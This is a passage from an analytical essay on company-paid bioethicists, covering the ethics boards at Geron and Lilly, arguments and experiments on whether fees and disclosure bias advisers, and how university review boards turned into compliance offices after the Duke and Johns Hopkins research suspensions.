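In Brian's study, this is the best example of ethicists slowing a company down. A delay that long is expensive for a start-up that is always short of money. But only West and the board vouch for it, and both expected Congress to go through the paperwork, so a careful consent process also protected the company.

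Glenn McGee, one of the board's bioethicists, resigned in October 2000. He later told a Senate committee that he left because the company had not informed him about its animal cloning and had pursued patents excessively. The other members replied that he had never attended a meeting. West still apologised to him, and admitted that he had not told everyone on the board about cloning an endangered ox.

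A 2006 press release said that the company's scientists could make stem cells without destroying embryos, but their experiment had destroyed 16. When Green had to explain at a Senate hearing why the *Washington Post* had quoted him as saying that no embryo was harmed, he said the reporter had cut his sentence short. One board member told Brian that the board's greatest mistake was not insisting on seeing press releases before they went out. An ethicist who asks to see them wants to prevent misleading claims, but is also moving closer to public relations work.

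By then West was no longer in charge. Members used to discuss experiments before they began, but now they saw the manuscript when the scientists had finished, sometimes when it was already in press. They met less often, and mostly when the company had just raised money. Nobody had to stop them from writing about the company's work, because they could only write about what they had heard of.

### Lilly's Bioethics Committee

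Lilly's committee grew out of a scandal over drug trials. In 1996 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on its front page that the company was using homeless people in Phase I trials, the first tests of a new drug in humans. All twelve participants its reporters interviewed were homeless and admitted to drinking heavily just before and after the trials. The Food and Drug Administration had rebuked Lilly in 1994 for enrolling alcoholics.

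Bruce Jennings of the Hastings Center, to which Lilly still donated at the time, proposed a study of research on vulnerable people. Lilly instead hired him and three others as individual consultants to look only at its own trials. The others included Tom Beauchamp, co-author of the textbook on the four principles, and Robert Levine, an authority on clinical research ethics. They interviewed doctors, nurses, volunteers and people who ran shelters, and gave Lilly a confidential 80-page report. They had negotiated beforehand for the right to publish their general views if they left out the details of Lilly's operation.

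Their article is one of the industry-funded papers that Elliott complained about. It argued that there is no ethical justification for excluding homeless people from trials as a class, partly because exclusion would deprive them of a way to earn money. Critics cite it as proof that companies buy the ethics they want. The conclusion suited Lilly, but it is respectable, and the consultants also made suggestions that did not suit Lilly, such as offering the volunteers addiction counselling and help finding jobs. Lilly didn't adopt those suggestions. Jennings still defends the argument, though he told Brian that it assumed a very good system for protecting research subjects was in place, which he had since come to doubt.

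In 1999 Lilly set up a Bioethics Committee of senior staff from departments such as research, law and patient safety, with Beauchamp and Levine as outside members. The early enthusiasm faded and meetings became irregular. Tim Garnett inherited the chair when he became chief medical officer in 2008, but he had no time to revive the committee and passed it to Don Therasse, the vice president for patient safety. Therasse then appointed Luann Van Campen as the company's first full-time bioethicist. She had spent ten years in Lilly's scientific communications and had a master's degree in bioethics. A year later she hired a second bioethicist, also from inside the company.

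Van Campen sorted requests for advice into three tiers, an idea she got from Roche's website. She and Therasse answered the simpler questions as they came in. Questions that were broader or needed several departments went to the internal committee, which met monthly. Only the most complex questions, or those with consequences for the whole business, waited for the quarterly meeting with Beauchamp and Levine. In the first year, thirteen requests went no further than the first tier. The tiers made the service faster and left the outside members more time for hard cases. But the outside members heard about a problem only if one Lilly employee had decided to ask and another had judged the question difficult enough.

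The advice wasn't binding at any tier. Therasse saw this as an advantage, because researchers were more willing to consult a committee that couldn't stop them, and he thought few people would feel good about ignoring an ethics committee's advice after asking for it. To find out whether he was right, the programme sent a questionnaire to 18 people who had received advice. Only five replied, and all five were satisfied and said they had implemented the advice. People who ignored the advice may well have been less likely to reply, and the five who did reply might have done the same thing without consulting the committee.

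People at Lilly most often cited the committee's stem-cell paper as an example of its influence. A scientist in the regenerative biology group had asked what the existing guidelines allowed, then worked with Van Campen on a revision that the company adopted as policy. Van Campen regarded this as a model, because Lilly had settled its ethical position and its business strategy together, before most of the research began. Garnett was less impressed. Lilly was doing very little stem-cell work, and most of the people doing it had helped write the paper, so they "kind of knew what the answer was". He could not say that the paper had changed their work at all.

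Other influence is harder to trace. Beauchamp helped write the principles for Lilly's clinical trials, which ran in more than 50 countries. Those principles could matter more than everything else the committee did, but nobody has shown which trials they changed. The committee also revised a paper on compassionate use, the supply of unapproved drugs to very sick patients, but Lilly would not say whether its practice had changed much as a result.

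Criticism from outside sometimes had clearer effects. Beauchamp said Lilly had stopped running trials in certain countries because of it. He thought this was often a bad outcome, because the company left behind empty clinics and people who had lost a source of income.

### Zyprexa and the sales department

In 2009, when the committee was almost ten years old, Lilly received what was then the largest criminal fine in American history for promoting its antipsychotic drug Zyprexa for unapproved uses. Manufacturers may not market a drug for such uses, although doctors may prescribe it for them.

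Lilly's Bioethics Committee had no say over marketing. It belonged to the research division, while the business side had a separate Ethics and Compliance group, whose job was to make sure the company obeyed the law. Therasse said his people had neither the time nor the expertise to work with the business side on larger issues. Beauchamp at first insisted to Brian that outside ethicists should deal only with the scientists. In a second interview, he described an "absolute firewall" between research and marketing and called it unfortunate, because most of the ethical conflicts were in marketing.

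There is no sign that Lilly ever asked a bioethicist to defend how it sold Zyprexa, as we would expect if it had been buying opinions. Its ethicists were no obstacle to those sales because their remit covered research and not marketing, rather than because they were paid. If Lilly had replaced Beauchamp and Levine with its fiercest critics, unpaid but under the same rules, they could have criticised consent forms as severely as they liked, and the sales staff would have carried on as before. If it had instead shown Beauchamp and Levine the sales plans, they could have objected despite their fees. Beauchamp admitted to being "biased to think favorably of the company", but one doesn't need to be very independent to object to illegal marketing. We can't tell from the fine whether money influenced the advice they did give on research.

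A committee's remit can also be narrowed without anyone planning it. Lilly created the committee after a scandal about trials and put it with the people who ran trials. This limit on its remit was convenient for the sales department, but that doesn't prove anyone set it for that reason.

The division between bioethics and business was never quite as natural as it sounds. Some abuses involve both, such as ghostwriting, in which a prominent doctor signs a paper that somebody else wrote to help sell a drug. Bioethicists and business strategists also worked together on the stem-cell paper, Van Campen's favourite success, so they evidently could cooperate when the subject was minor for the company. Garnett conceded that Lilly had a serious credibility problem and had to deal with the crossover between science and commerce. But when Brian asked about plans, the bioethics staff talked about publicising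 their service, designing templates and improving the questionnaire.

### Interviews with managers at 13 companies

Mackie, Taylor and colleagues, a mostly Toronto-based group, had already tried to study more companies. Their 2006 paper, *Lessons on Ethical Decision Making from the Bioscience Industry*, drew on over 100 interviews with managers and executives at 13 firms. It looked at the mechanisms these firms used, such as ethics departments, advisory boards, and training or discussion sessions for staff.

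Kathy Jo Wetter, writing for the ETC Group, an advocacy organisation, assured her readers that the article was not a joke. She quoted the researchers as saying they had chosen companies with "interesting and varied mechanisms" for dealing with ethical questions. That is a sensible way to find out which mechanisms exist, but not whether they work, because the sample included no companies without them, and managers are unlikely to tell a visiting researcher that their ethics programme is useless.

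The researchers acknowledged this last problem, but Boyd and Rogers (2006), in *Industry and Bioethics*, thought they had missed two others. First, they never defined "ethics", as if business ethics and medical ethics required the same things. Second, several of them had ties to industry, including to companies in the study, and some of those companies had given them money after it. The researchers had disclosed all of this but had not discussed how it might have affected their work. Boyd and Rogers conceded that nobody had shown a bias in industry-funded bioethics, but they considered it naive to think bioethicists immune to something that had demonstrably affected medical researchers.

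In *Authors' Reply* (2006), Mackie and colleagues responded irritably, referring their critics to a book in which they had explained what they meant by ethics. They said that most of their funding was public, that researchers with ties to a company had stayed out of that company's case, and that they had met clinical research's standard of disclosure. Anyone who doubted the results, they said, should "roll up their sleeves" and repeat the study. They argued that if disclosure were not enough, nobody with real experience of these companies could ever study them, a situation they compared to *Alice in Wonderland*.

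Keeping researchers away from companies they have ties to is a real safeguard, and the critics should have given it more credit. But it doesn't address money that researchers expect to receive afterwards. The appeal to replication is weaker than it looks. A second team could catch the first one misreporting its interviews, but it would need the companies' permission, and it would be interviewing the same sort of managers, who could give it an equally flattering account of themselves. Brian did later do this kind of research herself, with companies she chose, and much of her methods section is about people who wouldn't talk to her.

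According to the reply, the authors also believed that managers who have a process for discussing ethics will begin to make hard decisions "openly and consciously". Lilly had such a process. The stem-cell paper supports this belief a little, but Zyprexa shows that a process may not cover the hardest decisions.

### Who decides

Brian concludes that critics of these boards have paid too much attention to fees and secrecy. She is more concerned that companies are taking over work that used to belong to governments: deciding which values should guide a new technology and which objections deserve an answer. Geron's guidelines and the rules for egg donors are examples. SmithKline Beecham took part in public policy more directly. Poste wrote policy papers after the board's discussions and lobbied the British government on the company's behalf, and the House of Lords quoted his paper on biobanks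 (stores of human tissue and data). Citizens had no way of knowing that Poste's board existed, whereas they can read the transcripts of a federal bioethics commission.

She is largely right about fees. The board that took the least money had the most influence for a while, then lost it for reasons unrelated to pay. Her argument about secrecy is less convincing.

The companies kept their records private, which explains most of what remains uncertain about these boards, such as why SmithKline Beecham avoided certain genetic tests or what became of Lilly's 13 unanswered questionnaires. Brian doubts that seeing more would have changed her analysis much. That is plausible for how members understood their work, but not for what they changed. The law professor Rebecca Dresser had the same difficulty in *Private-sector research ethics* (2006), where she examined the ethics statements on drug companies'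 websites. Brian reports that Dresser thought such statements could be marketing, a substitute for regulation or a sincere commitment, and that outsiders could hardly tell which.

It is also doubtful that the ethicists did much governing. Executives kept the final decision at all three companies Brian studied, and each ethics board depended heavily on one or two executives. Poste's board ended when he left, West's declined after he left, and Lilly's revived when Garnett found a colleague with time for it. Brian connects this with management research finding that an ethics programme's effect on everyday decisions depends largely on senior managers' commitment. No law required these companies to have an ethics board, so a new executive could let one lapse without having to explain why.

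## Does being paid by a company change an ethicist's judgment?

We can't tell from the three boards Brian studied whether a fee changes what an ethicist thinks, but the critics' main arguments don't depend on how any particular board behaved. Two of them come from Elliott, who argued in 2001 that taking the money is wrong even if it changes nothing, and that outsiders would have no way of telling if it did change something.

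### A role of public trust

Elliott imagines a policeman who takes money to overlook a speeding violation and then writes the ticket anyway. The money hasn't influenced him, but he has still accepted a bribe. The argument Elliott builds on this example goes roughly as follows:

1. People whose role depends on public trust must not have a financial interest in violating the duties of that role, or appear to have one.
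2. Bioethicists have such a role, because their credibility rests on the belief that they have no financial interest in what they examine.
3. A company's fee gives a bioethicist a financial interest in what she examines.
4. So a bioethicist should not take fees from a company whose conduct she examines, whether or not they would influence her.

Elliott's example of the policeman oversimplifies the question, because the policeman took the money on the understanding that he would neglect his duty, while an ethicist is normally hired to give her honest opinion. Elliott's other example, a judge whose salary comes from corporate litigators, is better, because we would want to remove that judge even if he had promised nothing. But a judge also differs from an ethicist, because his rulings bind people who had no say in choosing him, whereas a company can ignore its ethicist and often does.

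*What is Wrong with “Ethics for Sale”?* (2007), a law-journal article that compares bioethicists with lawyers and accountants, rejects the idea that the public defers to bioethicists. It argues that people don't accept bioethicists' opinions about right and wrong "carte blanche", but trust them to highlight and clarify the issues. This is probably how most people treat bioethicists, but it doesn't fully answer Elliott. Someone who relies on a bioethicist to point out the issues has good reason to mind if a company is paying her and she leaves one out.

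Elliott is more convincing about consultants' other work. They teach, write for journals, appear on television and sit on IRBs, and their audiences generally assume that they have no stake in the companies they discuss. A student whose professor defends stem-cell companies in class would want to know that one of those companies employs the professor.

The example of the judge suggests that disclosing a fee isn't always enough, since announcing in court that one side pays the judge would not make the trial fair. So the argument supports a strict rule for ethicists who decide on other people's behalf, such as members of an IRB, and at least openness from those who teach or write. It doesn't show that a private adviser does wrong by charging for her time. The case is harder when a company keeps the advice private but tells the press it has consulted an ethicist, because it is then using her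 reputation for independence while paying her.

Evan DeRenzo, who billed Janssen by the hour, told Elliott that "objectivity is a myth" and that nobody takes part in an activity without some interest in how it turns out. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks unpaid ethicists are neutral. They have religious and political commitments, friends and careers, and Zoloth's point about the attractions of access also applies to them.

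A fee may still make a difference even if no ethicist is perfectly impartial. Elliott, in *On Pharma-Funded Ethicists*, says that scrapping conflict-of-interest rules because nobody is perfectly impartial would be like giving up showers because nobody is perfectly clean. The rules are only meant to stop financial interests from compromising professional duties. One could add that ethicists' personal commitments differ, so in a large group they partly offset one another, while drug-company money pulls everyone who takes it toward drug companies. A reader who commented on Elliott's piece noted that other funders have interests too. Health insurers save money when patients decline further treatment, and the reader said insurers were happy to sponsor ethicists who argue against futile care. That seems a reason to worry about insurers as well.

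Elliott was responding to Rob MacDougall, who, by Elliott's rather sarcastic account, had compared a company's ethicist to a lawyer representing a client. Being an advocate isn't dishonest, but a lawyer faces an opponent in front of a judge who knows which side the lawyer is on, and inside a company there is usually no opponent. If the ethicist is an advocate, her approval of a plan should count for about as much as the company lawyer's.

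### Ethicists and auditors

Thomas Donaldson, who directed the ethics programme at the Wharton School, preferred to compare ethics consultants to the outside accountants who audit a company's books. According to Elliott, Donaldson's point was that the company pays accountants too, but they stay honest because they need a reputation for integrity. Elliott called the comparison "deeply misleading", and his objection can also be set out in steps:

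1. A need for a good reputation keeps a paid assessor honest only if outsiders can detect a dishonest assessment.
2. Outsiders can detect an auditor who ignores false accounts.
3. They can't detect a dishonest ethicist, because ethicists disagree widely for legitimate reasons and are free to change their minds.
4. So the need for a good reputation won't keep ethicists honest as it does auditors.

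Both men assumed that auditors were honest. Elliott's article came out in September 2001, and the energy company Enron went bankrupt before the end of that year. It had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had neither corrected nor exposed this. Daylian Cain, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, points out that by 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, and often did both for the same client. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) concluded from Enron and other scandals that the American system had failed to make auditors independent. They call the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals "moral seduction", because professionals often don't realize how compromised they are.

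The Enron case weakens Donaldson's argument more than Elliott's. Enron's auditor, Andersen, had a famous name to protect and worked in a trade with written standards, but these did not prevent bad auditing. Elliott, though, was too confident that outsiders reliably catch bad auditors. They caught Andersen late, and partly because companies that invent their profits tend to run out of money. Bad ethics advice doesn't lead to anything like a bankruptcy that would help outsiders notice it.

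Rasmussen (2006), in *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations*, similarly argues that we can often check afterwards whether a doctor's treatment worked, but have no such test for a moral recommendation, which may be wrong even if everyone is satisfied with it. But she notes that some principles are settled. No bioethicist ought to condone a trial that deceives its participants, and one who did could expect her colleagues to notice. So Elliott overstates when he says that a savvy chief executive can find an ethicist to say "virtually anything". He is right about disputed questions, such as research on embryos, where companies have most reason to want an ethicist's opinion.

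Rasmussen thinks outright fraud is unlikely. A favourable opinion is worth something to a drug company, but probably not enough to risk the publicity of being caught buying one. That seems right about secret deals, but it doesn't apply to an ethicist whose view shifts toward her client's without her noticing.

Some experimental evidence supports Donaldson. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy set up a market in which advisers told clients how much jars of coins were worth and had an interest in making a jar seem more valuable. They concluded that forcing advisers to disclose this interest may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients. In this market, however, bad advice hurts the client. When a drug company's ethicist is too lenient, the company doesn't suffer, but patients and research subjects may, and they don't choose the ethicist. Competition for clients would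 then favour the ethicists whom companies like best. Auditors have the same problem, because the company hires them and investors rely on them.

### What researchers have measured

No one seems to have asked ethicists with and without company funding the same moral question and compared their answers. No one seems to have compared the conclusions of funded and unfunded bioethics articles either.

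The closest evidence is a 2008 survey by Sharp and colleagues of who paid for bioethics research. They examined articles reporting empirical studies in 14 bioethics journals between 1990 and 2004, and found that most of the money came from governments, foundations and universities. They concluded that the data did not support the widespread concern that industry was co-opting bioethics research. De Vries and Keirns, in *Does Money Make Bioethics go 'Round?*, objected that the survey left out the 94.7% of articles that weren't empirical, along with all the consulting that never leads to a publication. It also relied on whatever funding authors had chosen to disclose. De Vries and Keirns are right, and even a complete list of funders would show only who paid for the articles, not whether the money affected the conclusions.

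We have to rely on studies of other professions. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the accounting standards had no clear answer. They told half of the auditors that the company in question had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor considering investing in it. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others, and experience made no difference.

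The gap is modest, but the auditors had good reason to be careful. They gained nothing by favouring anyone, never met a client, and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". All of them had also recently worked at Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and several worried that having worked there would reflect badly on them.

In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues varied how agents were paid. They put 112 participants into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of an imaginary company and an agent for each side. Some agents earned a flat $9, some earned a share of their client's gains, and some hoped that the client would reward them with future business. After advising their clients, the agents privately wrote down what they thought the company was worth. They could earn a bonus for coming close to the estimate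 of a panel of professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million, and the method of payment had no significant effect on these estimates. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $130,000 on average, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

In public, only 17% of the agents who hoped for future business endorsed their client's own valuation without changes, compared with about half of the other agents. But two-thirds of the revisions they suggested favoured the client even more, so their frequent disagreement is weak evidence of independence. An ethicist who often disagrees with a company may likewise be helping it get what it wants.

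If ethicists are like these agents, refusing the fee won't do much good, and an unpaid member of a company's ethics board could drift toward the company's view as easily as a paid one. In a third experiment, every agent got a flat $9, and the two sides' private estimates were still about $5 million apart. This evidence is limited, though, because the second experiment had only 56 agents, divided among three kinds of payment, and could have missed a moderate effect. The agents were also paid only a few dollars, far less than a yearly retainer, and their job was to help someone bargain, while an ethicist's job is supposed to include saying no.

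An experiment on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists comes closer to ethics consulting. Daniel Murrie, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues paid 108 of them $400 each to judge how likely sex offenders were to reoffend. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the experts believed they were doing a real consultation, some for the prosecution and some for the defence, but they were all assessing the same four men. Each met an actor playing the lawyer for their side, who made slightly slanted remarks and hinted at more paid work. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores. The abstract reprinted in *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) reports differences as large as 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual conventions.

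The experiment paid experienced experts real money to score mostly genuine files. The bias was much greater on the more subjective of the two scoring tools. Ethicists have no scoring tool, so one might expect them to be at least as easy to sway. But the experiment had no group of experts working for neither side, and we can't tell how much of the effect came from the fee and how much from the lawyer's remarks. An ethicist who has defended a position in print for twenty years may also be harder to sway than someone filling in a form about a stranger.

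Working for one side affects the judgment of both auditors and forensic psychologists, and it probably affects bioethicists too. We can only guess how large the effect is, and the experiments suggest that being on the company's side may matter as much as its money.

### Does it help to disclose the fee?

Levy, the chairman of the rationing task force, thought company money was acceptable if it was disclosed, but the best-known experiment on disclosure suggests that it can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to estimate the value of jars of coins. Some students acted as advisers, who could study each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. The others saw the jar from a few feet away for about ten seconds, read an adviser's suggestion, and made their own estimate. They were paid more for more accurate estimates.

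Cain's dissertation gives the full results for the 147 students. The jars held $18.16 on average. When advisers also earned more for accurate estimates, they suggested $16.48. When they earned more for high estimates and the estimators didn't know this, they suggested $20.16. When a note in large type told the estimators, they suggested $24.16. Advisers whose interest was disclosed suggested values over $7 above what they privately thought, compared with $3.32 for those whose interest was secret.

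Estimators became more suspicious, but not suspicious enough. Advice given with a disclosed conflict was almost $8 higher than advice from advisers with no conflict, and estimators discounted it by only about $4 more. They earned less than estimators who had not been told about the conflict, while the advisers earned more.

The researchers suggest that an adviser may exaggerate because she feels entitled to once the other person has been warned, or because she expects the other person to discount her advice and wants to make up for it. They tested both explanations in their 2011 follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

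Other researchers have since found that disclosure helps, in experiments where advisers could build a reputation over several rounds, where the people they misled could punish them, or where the setting was medical and had a strong norm of putting patients first. Cain and Banker (2020) reviewed these results in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and argued that the experiments made it unrealistically clear when an adviser was lying, for instance because the advice fell outside a range that she knew to be correct. Cain was defending his own earlier finding, but the researchers who tested punishment had conceded much the same point, that in many real settings nobody can tell whether bad advice came from bias or bad luck.

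If Cain and Banker are right, ethicists are among the advisers for whom disclosure works badly, because it is almost never clear that an ethicist is lying. But the coin-jar result may not fully carry over, because advisers in that experiment earned more money for every extra dollar in somebody's guess, while an ethicist on a fixed retainer gains nothing directly by making her conclusion a little more favourable. Cain and Banker also describe experiments in which people followed advice they distrusted because they didn't want to seem suspicious of the adviser. The pressure was weaker when they could decline the advice privately, as readers of a journal article can.

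Disclosure can also hurt honest advisers. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments in which people were more inclined to change advisers after learning of a conflict of interest, even when the advice was demonstrably good. The Pfizer-funded article that condemned drug companies' gifts to doctors could lose readers in this way. Readers learn from a funding statement that an article may be biased, but not whether it is or by how much, so they are likely to discount some articles too little and others too much.

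### Sponsored trials and gifts to doctors

The largest body of evidence on company money concerns drug trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* cites a review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, which combined 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials. The review found that trials sponsored by drug and device companies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to draw a favourable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51) (Akl and Khamis, 2019, *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*). If half of the other trials reached favourable conclusions, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would. Cochrane rated the evidence on conclusions as low-certainty, and its results on harms were inconclusive.

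Newer figures show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. These figures don't include a comparison with trials that took no company money, and highly cited trials are probably more likely than most to have succeeded.

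All of this could happen without anyone's judgment changing, because companies choose which drugs to test and what to test them against. Akl and Khamis cite a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the new drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. A company can get a good result from an honest researcher by asking a convenient question. Similarly, Lilly's grant supported a discussion of who should receive Xigris, not whether it worked. The evidence about choosing convenient questions applies fairly well to ethicists, but the size of the effect doesn't, because a trial's data limit what its authors can claim and an ethics paper has no comparable limit.

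Papers in which experts give their opinion of existing evidence are more like ethics advice. Akl and Khamis describe a review of articles about rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug suspected of causing heart attacks. Authors who recommended the drug were 4.3 times as likely as its critics to have financial conflicts of interest. In another review, authors with financial ties to the industry were five times as likely to report no link between sugary drinks and weight gain. But the companies may have paid people who already agreed with them. The evidence on panels that write treatment guidelines is less clear. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review in which conflicts of interest were associated with 1.26 times as many favourable recommendations (interval 0.93 to 1.69), so there may be no effect.

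Akl and Khamis summarise a review of poorer countries in which drug company representatives visited about 90% of doctors, bringing drug samples, small presents or offers of travel. The reviewers thought this could affect what doctors prescribed. Perhaps it does, but representatives also bring information about their drugs, and it is hard to tell whether the gifts or the information influence doctors. Doctors also prescribe many times a day, often from habit, while an ethicist who spends a month on a report has more opportunity to notice that she is being generous to the company paying her. According to research that Cain cites, patients readily accept that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few can imagine this of their own doctor. Bioethicists may feel the same way about their colleagues and themselves.

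### Asking five ethicists

Murrie had to deceive his experts because real lawyers look for psychologists who they have reason to believe will support their side. A study of actual court cases therefore could not show whether experts were swayed by the side that hired them or hired because they already leaned its way. De Vries and Keirns say companies are savvy enough to choose bioethicists the same way. Nobody has counted how often they do, but a simple calculation shows how much it could matter.

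Suppose one ethicist in five would approve a certain plan. A company that asks one ethicist at random has a 20% chance of approval. If it asks five, who answer independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one approves rises to about 67% without any ethicist changing her mind.

| Share of ethicists who would approve | Company asks one | Company asks five | Company asks ten |
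|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 1 in 5 | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

For comparison, suppose payment makes each ethicist 1.34 times as likely to approve, a figure borrowed from Cochrane as an illustration. The chance that a single paid ethicist approves then rises from 20% to 27%. In this example, choosing among five unbiased ethicists helps the company far more than biasing one of them. If the company pays all five and chooses among them, the chance that at least one approves is 79%.

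Many real ethicists have learned from the same textbook and read the same journals, so five of them are more likely to refuse together than the calculation assumes, and the true figure would be lower than 67%. The figure also depends heavily on the question. *Bioethicists' Perspectives on Ethical Research* surveyed 824 American bioethicists about matters such as research without explicit consent and trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and found some areas of consensus. Where nearly everyone objects, a company may have to ask many ethicists. But a company that chooses from published work, as Hall's did, needs to contact only one ethicist. Even asking all five would cost little at $150 an hour, the average rate Frankel's consultants charged.

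Selection also makes an approval less informative. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be harmless or harmful, and that four ethicists in five would approve it if it were harmless and one in five if it were harmful. If an ethicist chosen at random approves, the probability that the plan is harmless rises to 80%. If the company asked five ethicists and tells us only that one of them approved, it rises to just 60%, because at least one of the five would approve a harmful plan about two times in three.

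Rasmussen doubts that a company does wrong by seeking an ethicist who shares its views. The ethicist gives her honest opinion and may not know why the company chose her. Rasmussen argues that requiring companies to hire opponents as well might produce only constant disagreement. That disagreement would still be useful to outsiders, who would learn more from hearing that four out of five ethicists had objected than from any statement about the fifth one's fee. Journals ask authors who paid them, but an author may not know how many other people the company asked first.

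## How did institutional review boards become compliance offices?

Researchers can't ignore an institutional review board (IRB) the way a company can ignore its ethicist. An IRB can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and must review the study again at least once a year (Hyman 2007, *The Pathologies of Institutional Review Boards*). None of the company boards that Brian studied could block work in this way. IRBs kept their blocking power, which one might expect to protect ethical review from outside pressure, but from the late 1990s much of their work passed from volunteer professors to paid staff. The staff's job was largely to make sure the institution could prove it had followed federal rules.

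The sociologist Sarah Babb, who joined Boston College's IRB in 2009, calls the new offices compliance bureaucracies. She uses "bureaucracy" to mean an efficient way for trained people to apply written rules on a large scale, and doesn't intend it as an insult. She interviewed more than fifty people, most of them current or former IRB administrators, so her account may be kinder to the offices than one based on interviews with researchers.

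### Colleagues judging colleagues

In *Behind Closed Doors*, Stark traces the boards to the Clinical Research Committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. In the 1950s this committee reviewed experiments by the agency's own scientists. According to Stark's *Victims in Our Own Minds* (2007), they thought it absurd to judge a study without the investigator in the room, because nobody knew the methods or the patients better.

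University researchers with NIH grants didn't have to go before a committee like this. Luther Terry, the Surgeon General, thought it was unnecessary because they had already been through scientific peer review. Government lawyers disagreed, and one of them wrote in 1965 that "too much has and can happen". Stark suspects he was thinking of a scandal over cancer research at a Brooklyn hospital, where the patients' lawyers wanted the NIH to pay because it had funded one of the doctors.

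Terry's successor, William Stewart, sided with the lawyers. In 1966 he required universities and hospitals with federal grants to set up their own review committees. He told administrators that their "wisdom and sound professional judgment" would determine what counted as consent, risk and a subject's rights. Stark argues that the aim was to move responsibility away from the NIH. For that purpose, having a properly constituted committee make the decision mattered more than what it decided, so the concern with procedure is older than the compliance offices.

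The National Research Act of 1974 gave the boards a legal basis, but for more than twenty years the government rarely checked on them closely. An unpaid professor usually ran each board with one clerical assistant. Babb calls this the era of approximate compliance, because the volunteers took the ethics seriously but often paid little attention to the letter of the regulations. By 1998 there was far more research to review, much of it commercial, and the health department's Inspector General warned that the boards couldn't cope, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001).

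### Duke and Johns Hopkins

The NIH's Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), which OHRP later replaced, was responsible for enforcing the rules. It made one on-site investigation between April 1997 and May 1998. From then until March 2000 it investigated ten institutions and suspended federally funded research at seven, according to CancerNetwork's *Inspector General Office Report Finds Little Progress IRB System Reform*.

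The suspension of human research at Duke University Medical Center frightened other institutions. The Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999) describes what OPRR found on a routine visit the previous December. The IRB sometimes met without a quorum, kept inconsistent records, and did not seriously review ongoing projects. It couldn't show that it had followed the special rules for research on children. Duke's director and assistant director of grants and contracts both sat on the board, which OPRR considered a conflict of interest. None of the listed faults was an injury to a subject, though poor review of ongoing projects could let one happen.

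OPRR rejected two plans for putting this right, and on 10 May 1999 it barred Duke from enrolling subjects. About 2,000 studies stopped, except for treatment that patients needed. A cardiologist had to send home a patient with chest pains on the first day of an experimental therapy. After months of failing to satisfy OPRR, Duke produced an acceptable plan in four days. It promised more training, quarterly reports and a second board. Duke also had to review 274 studies again, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Duke research ban echoes around US* (1999), which adds that Stanford had reviewed its own record-keeping in response to the ban. Emory University changed its procedures too.

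Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, died after inhaling a chemical called hexamethonium as a volunteer in a Johns Hopkins study of how the airways relax. In findings sent to Hopkins that July, OHRP (2001) reported that neither the investigators nor the board had obtained published evidence that the chemical could damage the lungs, though a routine search would have turned it up. The board also didn't know that the supplier had labelled the bottle for laboratory use only. The first volunteer to inhale the chemical had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days. The investigators didn't report this promptly, and they gave the chemical to others before the symptoms had cleared up.

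Only seven of the 31 numbered points in OHRP's letter concern this study. The others cover the Hopkins boards' general practices. The boards never discussed most new studies at a full meeting, and the medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. OHRP complained that the boards encouraged researchers to keep consent forms short, which led them to leave out important information. It also complained that the standard form was hard to understand and contained irrelevant material. Both complaints may have been fair, but together they would have left researchers unsure how long to make the next consent form.

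Although OHRP praised the board members' "sincere commitment" to protecting subjects, it suspended federally funded human research across Hopkins, including at the nursing school and the Applied Physics Laboratory. PBS's *Research Halt* reported that the suspension affected 2,400 experiments, 15,000 patients and volunteers, and $300 million in federal money. Most of the work resumed within days, but the remaining studies had to wait until a board approved them at a full meeting. OHRP wanted the minutes of these meetings to record a separate review and vote for each study.

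### Why universities hired specialists

After these cases, administrators had good reason to care about paperwork. OHRP could stop all federally funded human research at an institution, but it couldn't tell them exactly how to avoid this. It can issue guidance on the regulations but has no authority to set formal precedents. When Babb visited, its 22 employees oversaw more than ten thousand boards, and they usually audited a board only after hearing of a problem.

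An audit was unlikely, then, but potentially disastrous. Auditors can check whether enough members were present, whether the board considered each point in the regulations, and whether it recorded this, but they can't easily judge whether the board was wise to approve a particular study. The safest policy for an institution was therefore to read the rules strictly and document everything, which is tedious work that professors do badly in their spare time.

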